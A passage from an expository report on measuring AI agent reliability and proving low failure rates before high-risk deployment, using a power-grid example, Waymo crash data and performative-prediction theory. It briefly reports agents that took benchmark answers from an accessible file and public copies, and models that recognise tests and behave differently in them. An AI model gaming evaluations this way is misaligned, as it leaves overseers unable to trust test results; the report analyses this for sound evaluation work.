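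The results for safety were better. Recent models broke the rules of their task less often, and most violations were minor. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average so that averaging does not hide rare, severe failures. But their safety score is 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity. They cite Kaplan and Garrick for this formula, although Kaplan and Garrick had warned against reducing risk to such a product. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks can get the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4%.

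### Erratic and systematic errors

An error is systematic if the system makes it every time it is given the same case, and erratic if it makes it only sometimes. Engineers can map systematic errors and route the affected cases to people. Erratic errors are harder to map but easier to notice, because running the system several times before acting shows that its answers differ. In the simulator example, repeated runs would flag the fault that the system gets right three times out of five, but not the one it always gets wrong.

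More capable models do not seem to be moving clearly towards either kind. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and suggest that larger models vary because they know more ways to solve a task. But on the dashboard, the four most accurate agents have the highest outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87, and the least accurate agent comes next, with 0.80. An agent that nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails cannot be very inconsistent, so the score partly reflects accuracy.

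Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent that was right 79% of the time, with an outcome consistency of 0.84. If it had had the same 79% chance on every question, its expected consistency over five runs would have been only about 0.47, so its failures must cluster on particular questions. Not all of them are systematic, however, because a score of 0.84 over five runs means that the agent got between a sixth and a quarter of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

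The same agent had a discrimination score of 0.57 on GAIA, the lowest among the fifteen agents. Its failures followed a pattern, but its confidence barely reflected it.

### Would a more capable model make these measurements unnecessary?

Until models reach 100% accuracy, two equally accurate models can differ in what matters for deployment, because one fails on the same tasks every time and the other on a different set each time. A model that always succeeded would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim full confidence in every answer, so some people expect reliability to improve without separate work as models get better. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model with 100% accuracy, but reply that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep designing harder tests.

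The electricity network example supports the study's argument better than the study's own benchmarks do. Systems A and B are equally accurate, and far more accurate than any agent in the study, but having dispatchers take over during storms reduces the number of bad decisions only with A. More capable systems make fewer errors, but at 99.5% accuracy, a network that makes 20,000 decisions a year still makes 100 bad ones. Accuracy would have to be much higher before the conditions in which errors occur stopped mattering.

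### How far to trust the measurements

The two benchmarks cover a narrow sample of what agents do, and neither involves a physical system. The team used one set-up of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and another might have given different results. A language model judged the safety violations and may have misjudged some. The team also turned off deliberate randomisation of outputs where a model allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use.

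Rabanser and colleagues tested how AI systems handle technical faults by injecting a fault into 20% of tool calls. In their published procedure, the test software then retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive tries, so only about 2% of all calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) end in an error. High scores on this test are weak evidence of how a system would handle a lasting fault, such as a sensor that fails for a whole night during a storm.

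The measurements have needed correction. The first version of the outcome-consistency formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, an error that four readers independently reported. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they had access to and from public websites that host copies of the benchmark. In many cases an agent had gone straight to such a site. The final version corrects the formula and blocks access to the file and the sites.

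The agents rated their confidence after they had finished, which is perhaps the most serious limitation for high-risk uses. A rating at that point is useful for a question about population figures, because someone can check the answer before relying on it. But if a system that switches power lines reports low confidence after it has sent current into a line, the warning comes too late, unless the utility makes the system propose each action and wait before carrying it out.

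### Forecasting success from the demands of a task

An outside assessor can make its forecast before the system does anything. Rabanser and colleagues found that failures clustered on particular tasks, which suggests that there is a pattern for an assessor to find. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) looked for that pattern in what each task demands. *Nature* published the final version in 2026. Its lead author, Lexin Zhou, also led the work that defined predictability in terms of validity.

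The method starts with 18 rubrics, each describing the levels of one demand, from 0 to 5 and above, with examples. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how much work it combines, which can make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, since even a poor model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. GPT-4o, a language model, applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

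The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions. For each demand, they found the level at which a model's success rate fell to 50%, and called this its ability. They can compare the resulting profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a new task. In their example with four scales, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the task needs level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2. Since a model fails half the time at the level of its ability, the operating envelope for a high-risk use would have to stop well below that level.

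To make forecasts, Zhou, Pacchiardi and their co-authors trained a separate assessor for each model. The assessor combines many decision trees to estimate, from a question's 19 ratings, the chance that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with an assessor that uses a numerical summary of the question's words, and with a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's text.

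They tested all three types on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives the AUROC of the assessor's forecasts, the same measure used for the agents' discrimination score. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Assessor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
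| Ratings of demands | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Text, through a retrained language model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings predict success no better than the retrained language model, but the assessor that uses them trains in four seconds instead of 300 hours. The ratings have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. On new benchmarks, the summary of the words does slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned which topics went with success in the old benchmarks.

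The drop on new benchmarks is largest for models that reason at length before answering. The score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to gaps in the combinations of demands that the training data covers, and partly to a shortage of questions hard enough that the best models get them wrong. If they are right, assessors need new, difficult tests to keep up as models improve.

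Some of the assessors' success on familiar tasks comes from how people write tests. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tried an assessor that used only ratings of how unusual a question was, how much work it involved and how hard its answer was to guess. It reached 0.742 on familiar tasks, but only 0.644 on new benchmarks. An assessor without those three ratings reached 0.827 and 0.731, so the other ratings are informative on their own.

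According to the supplement, the rubrics also cannot capture errors that arise from a model's sensitivity to wording. Two wordings of the same question normally get the same ratings, even if a model answers one correctly and the other wrongly. Rabanser and colleagues found that sensitivity to wording is one of the main differences between agents. Few tasks in the general-scales battery require an agent to interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions, so the battery's scores are weak evidence of how well an assessor would predict an agent's performance.

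Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of this method for a general audience, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. The figure resembles GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.882, which comes from new questions within familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct forecasts. Accuracy would also be a poor guide here, because predicting that o1 would succeed on every question would have been correct 84% of the time without identifying any failures.

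### What a score of 0.75 means for a handover

An AUROC of 0.75 means that if someone picks one success and one failure at random, there is a 75% chance that the assessor rated the success as more likely to succeed. A dispatcher needs to know how many bad decisions a handover would prevent and how much extra work it would cause, which AUROC does not measure.

The answer depends on how the assessor's scores are spread. Suppose its scores for good and bad decisions follow two bell curves of equal width, and the utility hands the 2,000 decisions with the worst forecasts to its dispatchers each year. With an AUROC of 0.75, these would include about 37 of the system's 100 bad decisions. If the dispatchers found them as difficult as storm decisions, they would get 2% wrong, or 40, so the handover would slightly increase the number of bad decisions.

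| How the utility chooses 2,000 decisions | AUROC | Bad decisions caught | Total bad decisions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No handover | – | 0 | 100 |
| Assessor as good as on new benchmarks | 0.75 | 37 | 103 |
| Assessor as good as on familiar tasks | 0.84 | 54 | 86 |
| System A, by the weather | 0.86 | 82 | 58 |

If the dispatchers got only 0.65% of the decisions wrong, which is their average for the year, total errors with the weaker assessor would fall to 76. To catch 90 of the 100 errors using an assessor with an AUROC of 0.75, the utility would have to hand over about 12,600 decisions, nearly two thirds of all decisions, and would have little reason to buy the system.

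The last row shows that predictors with similar AUROCs can catch different numbers of bad decisions. Using storms to predict System A's errors has an AUROC of 0.86, barely above the better assessor's 0.84, yet it catches 82 bad decisions instead of 54. Most of A's errors occur in one small, recognisable group of cases, while the better assessor rates many decisions as moderately likely to be wrong.

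PredictaBoard, a 2025 benchmark by Pacchiardi and colleagues, comes closer to what a buyer needs. It evaluates a language model and an assessor as a pair and measures how many cases they must reject to keep the error rate on the rest below a chosen limit. A utility could set that limit based on how much harm a bad decision can do, then judge whether it has enough dispatchers to handle the rejected cases.

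## What testing before deployment can show about rare failures

A limit on the error rate is useful only if someone can show that the system stays within it. A few thousand test cases are enough to measure an error rate of one in 200, but the errors that matter most in high-risk uses are far rarer. If none of them occurs in a test, their true rate could still lie anywhere within a wide range. Testing can rule out frequent severe failures, but by itself it usually cannot show that severe failures are as rare as safety targets require. Engineers can strengthen the evidence in several ways, each of which relies on an assumption they must defend.

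### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a share p of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n cases without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean run very unlikely, by convention less than 5% likely. The largest rate still possible is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

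p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

On the electricity network, a severe error is one that could kill a repair worker or overload a major line. To show that these errors occur less than once per million decisions, the utility would need to observe 3 million decisions without one. At 20,000 decisions a year, that would take 150 years. A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions, or 237 years.

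A one-year trial would show very little about the rate of severe errors. If the system made 20,000 decisions that year without a severe error, the 95% upper confidence bound on that rate would still be 3 in 20,000, or three severe errors a year at the same volume.

Other industries have set much stricter targets. An architect described the driver-assistance target below to Bosch and colleagues, and the other two targets come from *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). The times assume that every vehicle runs day and night.

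| Target: fewer than | Failure-free operation needed | Time to collect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 severe switching error per million decisions | 3 million decisions | 150 years on the utility's network |
| 1 driver-assistance failure per 100 million hours | 300 million hours | 340 years with 100 cars |
| 1 catastrophic aircraft failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 340 years with 1,000 aircraft |
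| 1 train-control failure per trillion hours | 3 trillion hours | 34,000 years with 10,000 trains |

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met the strict aviation target would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

### Why more testing does not close the gap

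In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli examined the obvious ways to avoid the long tests needed to measure very low failure rates. Testing many copies at once helps too little. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

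Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement does not work either. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after one fix and on 0.08% after six. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight target after 23 fixes, but the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs.

Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant programs fail independently. In one design, three teams each write a version of the program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, a system that runs once a second has about a one in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. Without independence, the chance could be as high as one in 100. Knight and Leveson tested for independence by running 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed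 together much more often than independent programs would. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone.

Littlewood and Strigini approach the problem by asking what a rational observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and watches a system run for a time t₀ without failing, should put the chance that it runs for a further time t at

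t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system has run for a year without failing, its chance of running a second year without failing is only 50%. An observer who can test a system for 1,000 hours, but wants a 50% chance that it will run for a million hours without failing, must more or less believe before testing that it will last that long.

Some products are extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this only because many copies had been in service for years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a mailing list on system safety similarly points out that most types of airliner have turned out to be safe, but a regulator has to decide whether a particular new type will be. Strigini (2025) says in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that even expensive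 analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable are often wrong, and that wickedness is not the reason.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real time. The switching system qualifies because it makes only two or three decisions an hour. A simulator that handled one a second would get through 3 million in 35 days, so the test need not take 150 years. Someone also has to judge whether each decision was safe. At a minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people, though software could probably do much of it. It is harder for the utility to know whether 3 million safe decisions in a simulator are good evidence about the real network.

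### What the calculation takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent, that the system stays the same, and that the test cases match real use in kind and frequency. An AI system in a control room can violate all three assumptions.

Test decisions may not be independent. Those made during one storm, for example, share the same failed sensors and the same out-of-date map. Suppose decisions come in batches of 50 and, in the worst case, each batch succeeds or fails as a whole. Then 3 million decisions count as only 60,000 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 50 times as high as it would be if every decision were independent. Using several copies of a model to check each other doesn't solve this. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended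 to fail together, so engineers cannot simply multiply their failure rates to get the chance that they all fail.

Estimating a failure rate from a test record assumes that the system does not change. If the vendor updates the model every three months, each version makes only 5,000 decisions on the network. A clean record for one version gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 6 in 10,000, which is 600 times the target. Combining the records of several versions would help only if the utility knew that no update had made the system worse. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failure.

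Pan and colleagues apply the same principle to AI, where a change to the model or to the documents or tools it uses can invalidate earlier evidence. Operators of safety-critical systems already have to retest and recertify them after changes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) predicts that machine learning will expand those requirements. If the utility refused all updates, it would keep every known fault, and the network would still change.

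**Representative cases.** System A, from the earlier comparison, gets 0.1% of routine decisions and 4.1% of storm decisions wrong. If the number of storm decisions doubles to 4,000 in a bad year and the total stays at 20,000, its bad decisions rise from 100 to 180, even though the system has not changed. The utility can calculate this increase because it knows both error rates. It doesn't know either rate for severe errors, and it may not know which conditions affect them. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

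A model may also behave differently in tests than in real use if it can recognise when it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The agents that found GAIA's answers on public websites exploited such a loophole.

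If a model behaves more cautiously whenever it detects a simulator, 3 million simulated decisions without a failure are evidence only of how it behaves in simulators, and another 3 million would not change that. A small model trained only on switch positions and line loads seems unlikely to do this. The concern is more serious if the vendor builds its system on a general-purpose language model, which may have learned a good deal about how people test AI. The utility could make the test more like real operation by feeding the system live data from the network and recording its proposals without carrying them out, but this would again yield only 20,000 decisions a year.

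### Driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that driverless cars are safe. Crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles, so the rule of three requires about 275 million miles without a death to show that driverless cars are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

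That figure assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) argued that estimates in the billions of miles relied on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles are enough to compare injury rates.

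Waymo, a driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. By its own analysis, its cars were in about 183 crashes that injured someone, 82% fewer than the estimated 1,024 for average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Three crashes caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the estimated 58 for human drivers.

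An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a smaller but still large difference over about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, whether or not anyone was hurt.

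The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Any fatal crashes in its data are among the three severe crashes. If none of those was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, roughly the national human death rate. If one was fatal, the bound is 1.7, and if all three were, it is 2.9. The comparison with the national rate is rough, because that rate counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and motorcycles. The fall in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, as does the absence of drunk driving and speeding. But this conclusion rests on an argument about causes, and the count of deaths cannot yet confirm it.

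The 271.3 million miles also come from many versions of Waymo's software. Waymo pools the data because dividing it would weaken the statistics, and notes that researchers have done the same with emergency braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is sensible for measuring the effect of the service so far, but it is a poor way to judge the version on the road today. If ten versions had each driven a tenth of the distance without a death, the upper bound for the newest would be 11 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, ten times the human death rate.

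Waymo accepts that these are separate questions. It approves each new version through its own assessments and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. It then uses the crash record as a check afterwards.

Waymo also collected most of these miles by carrying passengers, so the best evidence came after the decision to deploy. Waymo cites modelling by RAND which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That is a strong argument if the cars are slightly safer, but testing before deployment cannot establish that they cause slightly fewer deaths.

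On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, and that Waymo replied that the incidents at the closure involved no collisions or injuries. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It was the second halt to its freeway rides in California that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

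*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the ban alongside Waymo's crash record, and the two do not contradict each other. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because it has driven relatively few freeway miles. A crash count also leaves out a car that enters a construction zone without hitting anything, however close it came to the workers. The three cars at the closure were hardly independent trials, since they ran the same company's software and met the same unusual road layout.

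Averages can also hide differences between cities. In the institute's study, Waymo's cars crashed less than human drivers across four cities combined, but more than human drivers in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's later figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The two analyses cover different years and different kinds of crash, so both could be right.

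### Combining tests with prior confidence

If testing alone provides too little evidence, engineers can add what they know about how a system was built. Conservative Bayesian inference does this while assuming as little as possible. The engineers only have to estimate θ, the probability that the system will never make a severe error. They don't have to estimate how often severe errors would occur if the system can make them, because the method uses the rate that gives the worst forecast.

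Let u be the chance that a flawed system gets through a year without a severe error. After one clean year, the chance of a severe error in the second year is at most the largest value, over all u, of

(1 − θ) × u × (1 − u) / (θ + (1 − θ) × u)

The result is 2.6% if the engineers were 90% confident beforehand, and 17% if they were 50% confident. It was 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who started with no opinion. What people can conclude from the same clean year therefore depends heavily on what they believed before it began.

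The method is only as reliable as the value used for θ. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) examines how well assessors can judge that software has no faults. A vendor's history could support a value for θ. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, its expected chance of succeeding in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight justify 90%. But few vendors have eight comparable products that have each proved extremely reliable.

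A figure of 90% may be defensible for a short program that people can read line by line. It is much harder to defend for a learned model that already makes 100 bad decisions a year, because engineers would have to believe that none of its errors could ever be severe.

### Simulating rare events

Simulation can reduce the number of tests needed by presenting dangerous conditions far more often than they arise in use, then correcting the results for how rare they are. Suppose severe switching errors are possible only when two faults coincide with a failed sensor, which happens in one decision in 10,000. The system meets its target of fewer than one severe error per million decisions if it makes a severe error in fewer than 1% of those cases. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 simulations of those cases without a severe error, instead of 3 million simulations of ordinary decisions.

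Most of the reduction in test cases depends on the assumption that severe errors occur only in the dangerous combination. To check by testing that they never occur in the other 9,999 out of 10,000 decisions, the utility would again need about 3 million cases. It also has to know how rare the combination is, but ten years of records would contain only about 20 examples.

Mechanical engineers can often infer that a part will be reliable in use by testing it under more stress than it will meet there. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this inference rarely works for software, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than above some level of stress.

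Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the collision, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software can avoid the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers cause, but weaker evidence about new kinds that only software would cause, because records of human crashes don't include them.

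### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

An ordinary pass-or-fail test records a near failure and an easy success as the same result. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the probability that a language model will produce a given harmful output in response to each test query, even if that probability is tiny. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

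In experiments, forecasts from small sets of queries could predict harmful behaviour in sets up to 1,000 times as large. If the method worked equally well for switching decisions, 3,000 test cases could support a forecast for 3 million decisions. The vendor would need a graded measure of danger for every case, such as the probability that the system assigns to closing a switch on a line under repair.

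The forecast assumes that the pattern among the worst cases continues beyond the data, and that real cases come from the same distribution as the tests. It works well for errors that become gradually more likely as cases get harder. The trend would not reveal a new type of switch that the system always misreads, or behaviour that a model shows only when it does not detect a test.

### Proving that small parts are correct

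Formal verification can show that a program has a required property for every possible input, which testing a sample of inputs cannot do, however large the sample. Engineers describe the program and the property mathematically, then prove that the property always holds.

It isn't possible to prove that a large AI model will always switch power lines safely, partly because nobody can define "safely" completely. But the utility could put a small program, called an interlock, between the AI system and the switches to block any command to energise a line on which a repair crew is registered. That rule is short enough that engineers could state it exactly and prove that the interlock follows it.

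Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof can contain a mistake, although they expected better techniques to reduce this risk. The more fundamental problem is that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. If a crew forgets to register, the interlock will allow current into the line, just as its designers proved it would. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that no real application was yet small and well understood enough for proof to give practically complete assurance. Engineers have since verified some small but complete programs, including the operating-system kernel seL4, but these proofs also depend on descriptions that may be wrong.

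### A simple backup

Software may not need to be extremely reliable if something else can prevent its errors from causing harm, a possibility Bishop explores in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* One approach pairs a complex main system with a backup simple enough that it may have no faults. Burns and Littlewood develop this idea from earlier work by Littlewood and Rushby in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*.

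Suppose the vendor's tests show that the AI system proposes a severe error in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions. This takes 30,000 clean decisions, or about eight hours in the fast simulator. Suppose also that, after checking the proof, the engineers put the chance of any fault in the interlock at 1%. Even if a faulty interlock failed every time the AI system did, the expected rate of severe errors getting through would be below

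1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

This meets the target with a hundredth of the testing. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant versions does not apply in the same way, because the engineers do not have to show that the two parts fail independently. They only have to justify their 1% doubt and make sure that the tests and the proof do not share a mistake, such as a wrong map of the network.

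The calculation also assumes that the interlock covers every kind of severe error. An interlock that enforces a rule about registered crews can be simple, but one that predicts whether a switch will overload a distant line needs a model of the whole network, which makes it complex.

Blocking a command is not always safe either. A power network has to keep running, whereas a driverless car can usually stop, though stopping on a freeway is dangerous. If the interlock wrongly blocks a command during a storm, a hospital may stay without mains power until someone finds another route for the supply. The interlock therefore needs to pass the decision to someone else. On this network that would be the dispatchers, who may already be busy.

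## How the effects of a deployment change over the years

Tests before deployment measure an AI system among people who are not yet used to it. Once the system is in daily use, staff practise different skills, customers learn how it responds, and its decisions shape the data used to train the next version. The deployment's long-term impact consists of the effects that appear only after these changes. Because of them, the best way to use the system in the first year can later become a poor one, even if the system still works exactly as it did in the tests.

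### What counts as long-term impact

A failure that happens late is not necessarily a long-term impact. If a programming error present from the first day happens to cause a blackout in the ninth year, it could equally have caused one in the first week. Similarly, a catastrophe that people expect only once a century could happen tomorrow.

Long-term impact also differs from the sum of short-term effects. With System A handling routine faults and dispatchers handling storms, the utility expects 58 bad decisions in the first year. That would make 580 over a decade if every year were like the first, but the long-term impact of the deployment may change the yearly number.

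*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts the effects of AI into orders. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs, such as a correct or incorrect reading of a scan. Second-order effects are the longer-term outcomes of using it, such as a change in how radiologists look at scans. Third-order effects are broader changes that come from AI's role in society, which might include fewer students choosing radiology. Benchmarks measure only first-order effects, because they test the system on a fixed set of questions, without users whose habits could change.

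Adaptation does not always take years. In one group of Polish clinics, doctors' performance seems to have changed within about three months after the clinics introduced AI.

### The world changes and the model does not

Distribution shift, in which a system meets cases unlike those it was tested on, can build up slowly. Suppose the utility replaces 5% of its switches each year with a new type, on which System A gets 0.5% of routine decisions wrong instead of 0.1%. In the first year, its expected number of bad routine decisions rises from 18 to about 22. Chance alone typically moves a count of 18 up or down by about four, so the annual total would not raise concern. After ten years, half the switches are new and the expected number is 54 a year, three times the original figure.

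This mechanism does not quite fit the definition of long-term impact, because the new switches would have come with or without the AI system. The deployment is responsible for the harm only because the utility has by then arranged its staffing around the old error rate.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a model already in clinical use for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent check, its AUROC was only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. A doctor can notice when a single warning contradicts the patient's condition, but routine use had not revealed that the model's risk estimates were wrong across patients as a whole. Because the check measured performance only once, it cannot establish whether the model had declined or had never worked well where it was tested. Telling these apart requires repeated measurements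 from the first day of use.

The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on recent data. That should work for the new switches, but it is less reliable when the model's own predictions caused the change.

### Predictions that change what they predict

When a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative, meaning that acting on them influences the outcome. Traffic forecasts are another of its examples, because they change which roads drivers take.

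Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with settings θ. Each round of retraining then follows this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. The new model is the best one for the data that the old model produced. A model is at a stable point if retraining on the data it produced gives the same model.

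Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at a bank's ordinary interest rate. For each percentage point of risk it predicts, the bank adds enough interest to make another 0.5% of the group default. The bank's first model, trained on old records, predicts 10%, but the extra interest raises the default rate to 15%. The retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. The table shows this sequence and a second one in which borrowers respond more strongly. Each model after the first predicts the default rate in the row above it.

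| Model in use | Default rate if each predicted point adds 0.5 | Default rate if each predicted point adds 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 22% |
| Second | 17.5% | 36% |
| Third | 18.8% | 54% |
| Fourth | 19.4% | 74% |
| Fifth | 19.7% | 99% |
| Eventually | 20% | 100% |

With the weaker response, retraining settles at 20%. With the stronger one, it runs away until everybody defaults.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always settles at a single stable point if

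ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The constant γ measures how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from its best settings, and β limits how quickly the slope of the penalty changes when the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this factor is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε itself must be below 1. With the weaker response, the factor is one half, and the model's prediction is 10 points too low, then 5, then 2.5.

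Above the limit, retraining may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and otherwise crowd onto it. If the app predicts a jam, the road stays clear. Retrained on that outcome, the app predicts a clear road, and the road jams. Perdomo and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, in which the predictions alternate forever and no stable point exists.

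A stable point can also be a bad outcome. At 20%, the bank's model is perfectly calibrated, so a bank that monitored only accuracy would find nothing wrong. But half the defaults happen only because of the model's forecasts. If the bank had predicted no defaults and charged the ordinary rate, 10% would have defaulted. Even the average squared error would have been lower, 0.10 instead of 0.16.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved that, under further conditions, the stable model cannot be far from the best one if the data respond only weakly to the model. When the data respond more strongly, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns, retraining may settle on a model far from the best one or never settle. One remedy it describes is to limit how much the model can change in each round.

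The original theorem assumes that borrowers respond to a given model in the same way whenever the bank deploys it. But real borrowers learn from experience and may stop trusting the bank. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), covers extensions that account for lost trust and for several organisations retraining at once. In another extension, to generative models that learn from their own output, retraining settles if generated data make up a small enough part of the training data. With too much generated data, a model can degenerate. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) relates this problem to the wider theory of performative prediction.

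Most of this work is mathematical, and the experiments are partly artificial. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records for their starting population, but a formula determined how applicants reacted to the model. A utility can learn from the theorem what to measure, but not the value of ε on its own network. System A could well be performative. If it learned that one stretch of line was prone to faults and switched power around it more often, the extra switching would wear out the breakers there, and the resulting faults would seem to confirm what it had learned.

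### Lending rules with delayed effects

An organisation's rules for using predictions can also have delayed effects. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes a group's credit scores. In its simulation, borrowers gain 75 points if they repay and lose 150 if they default, so a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds.

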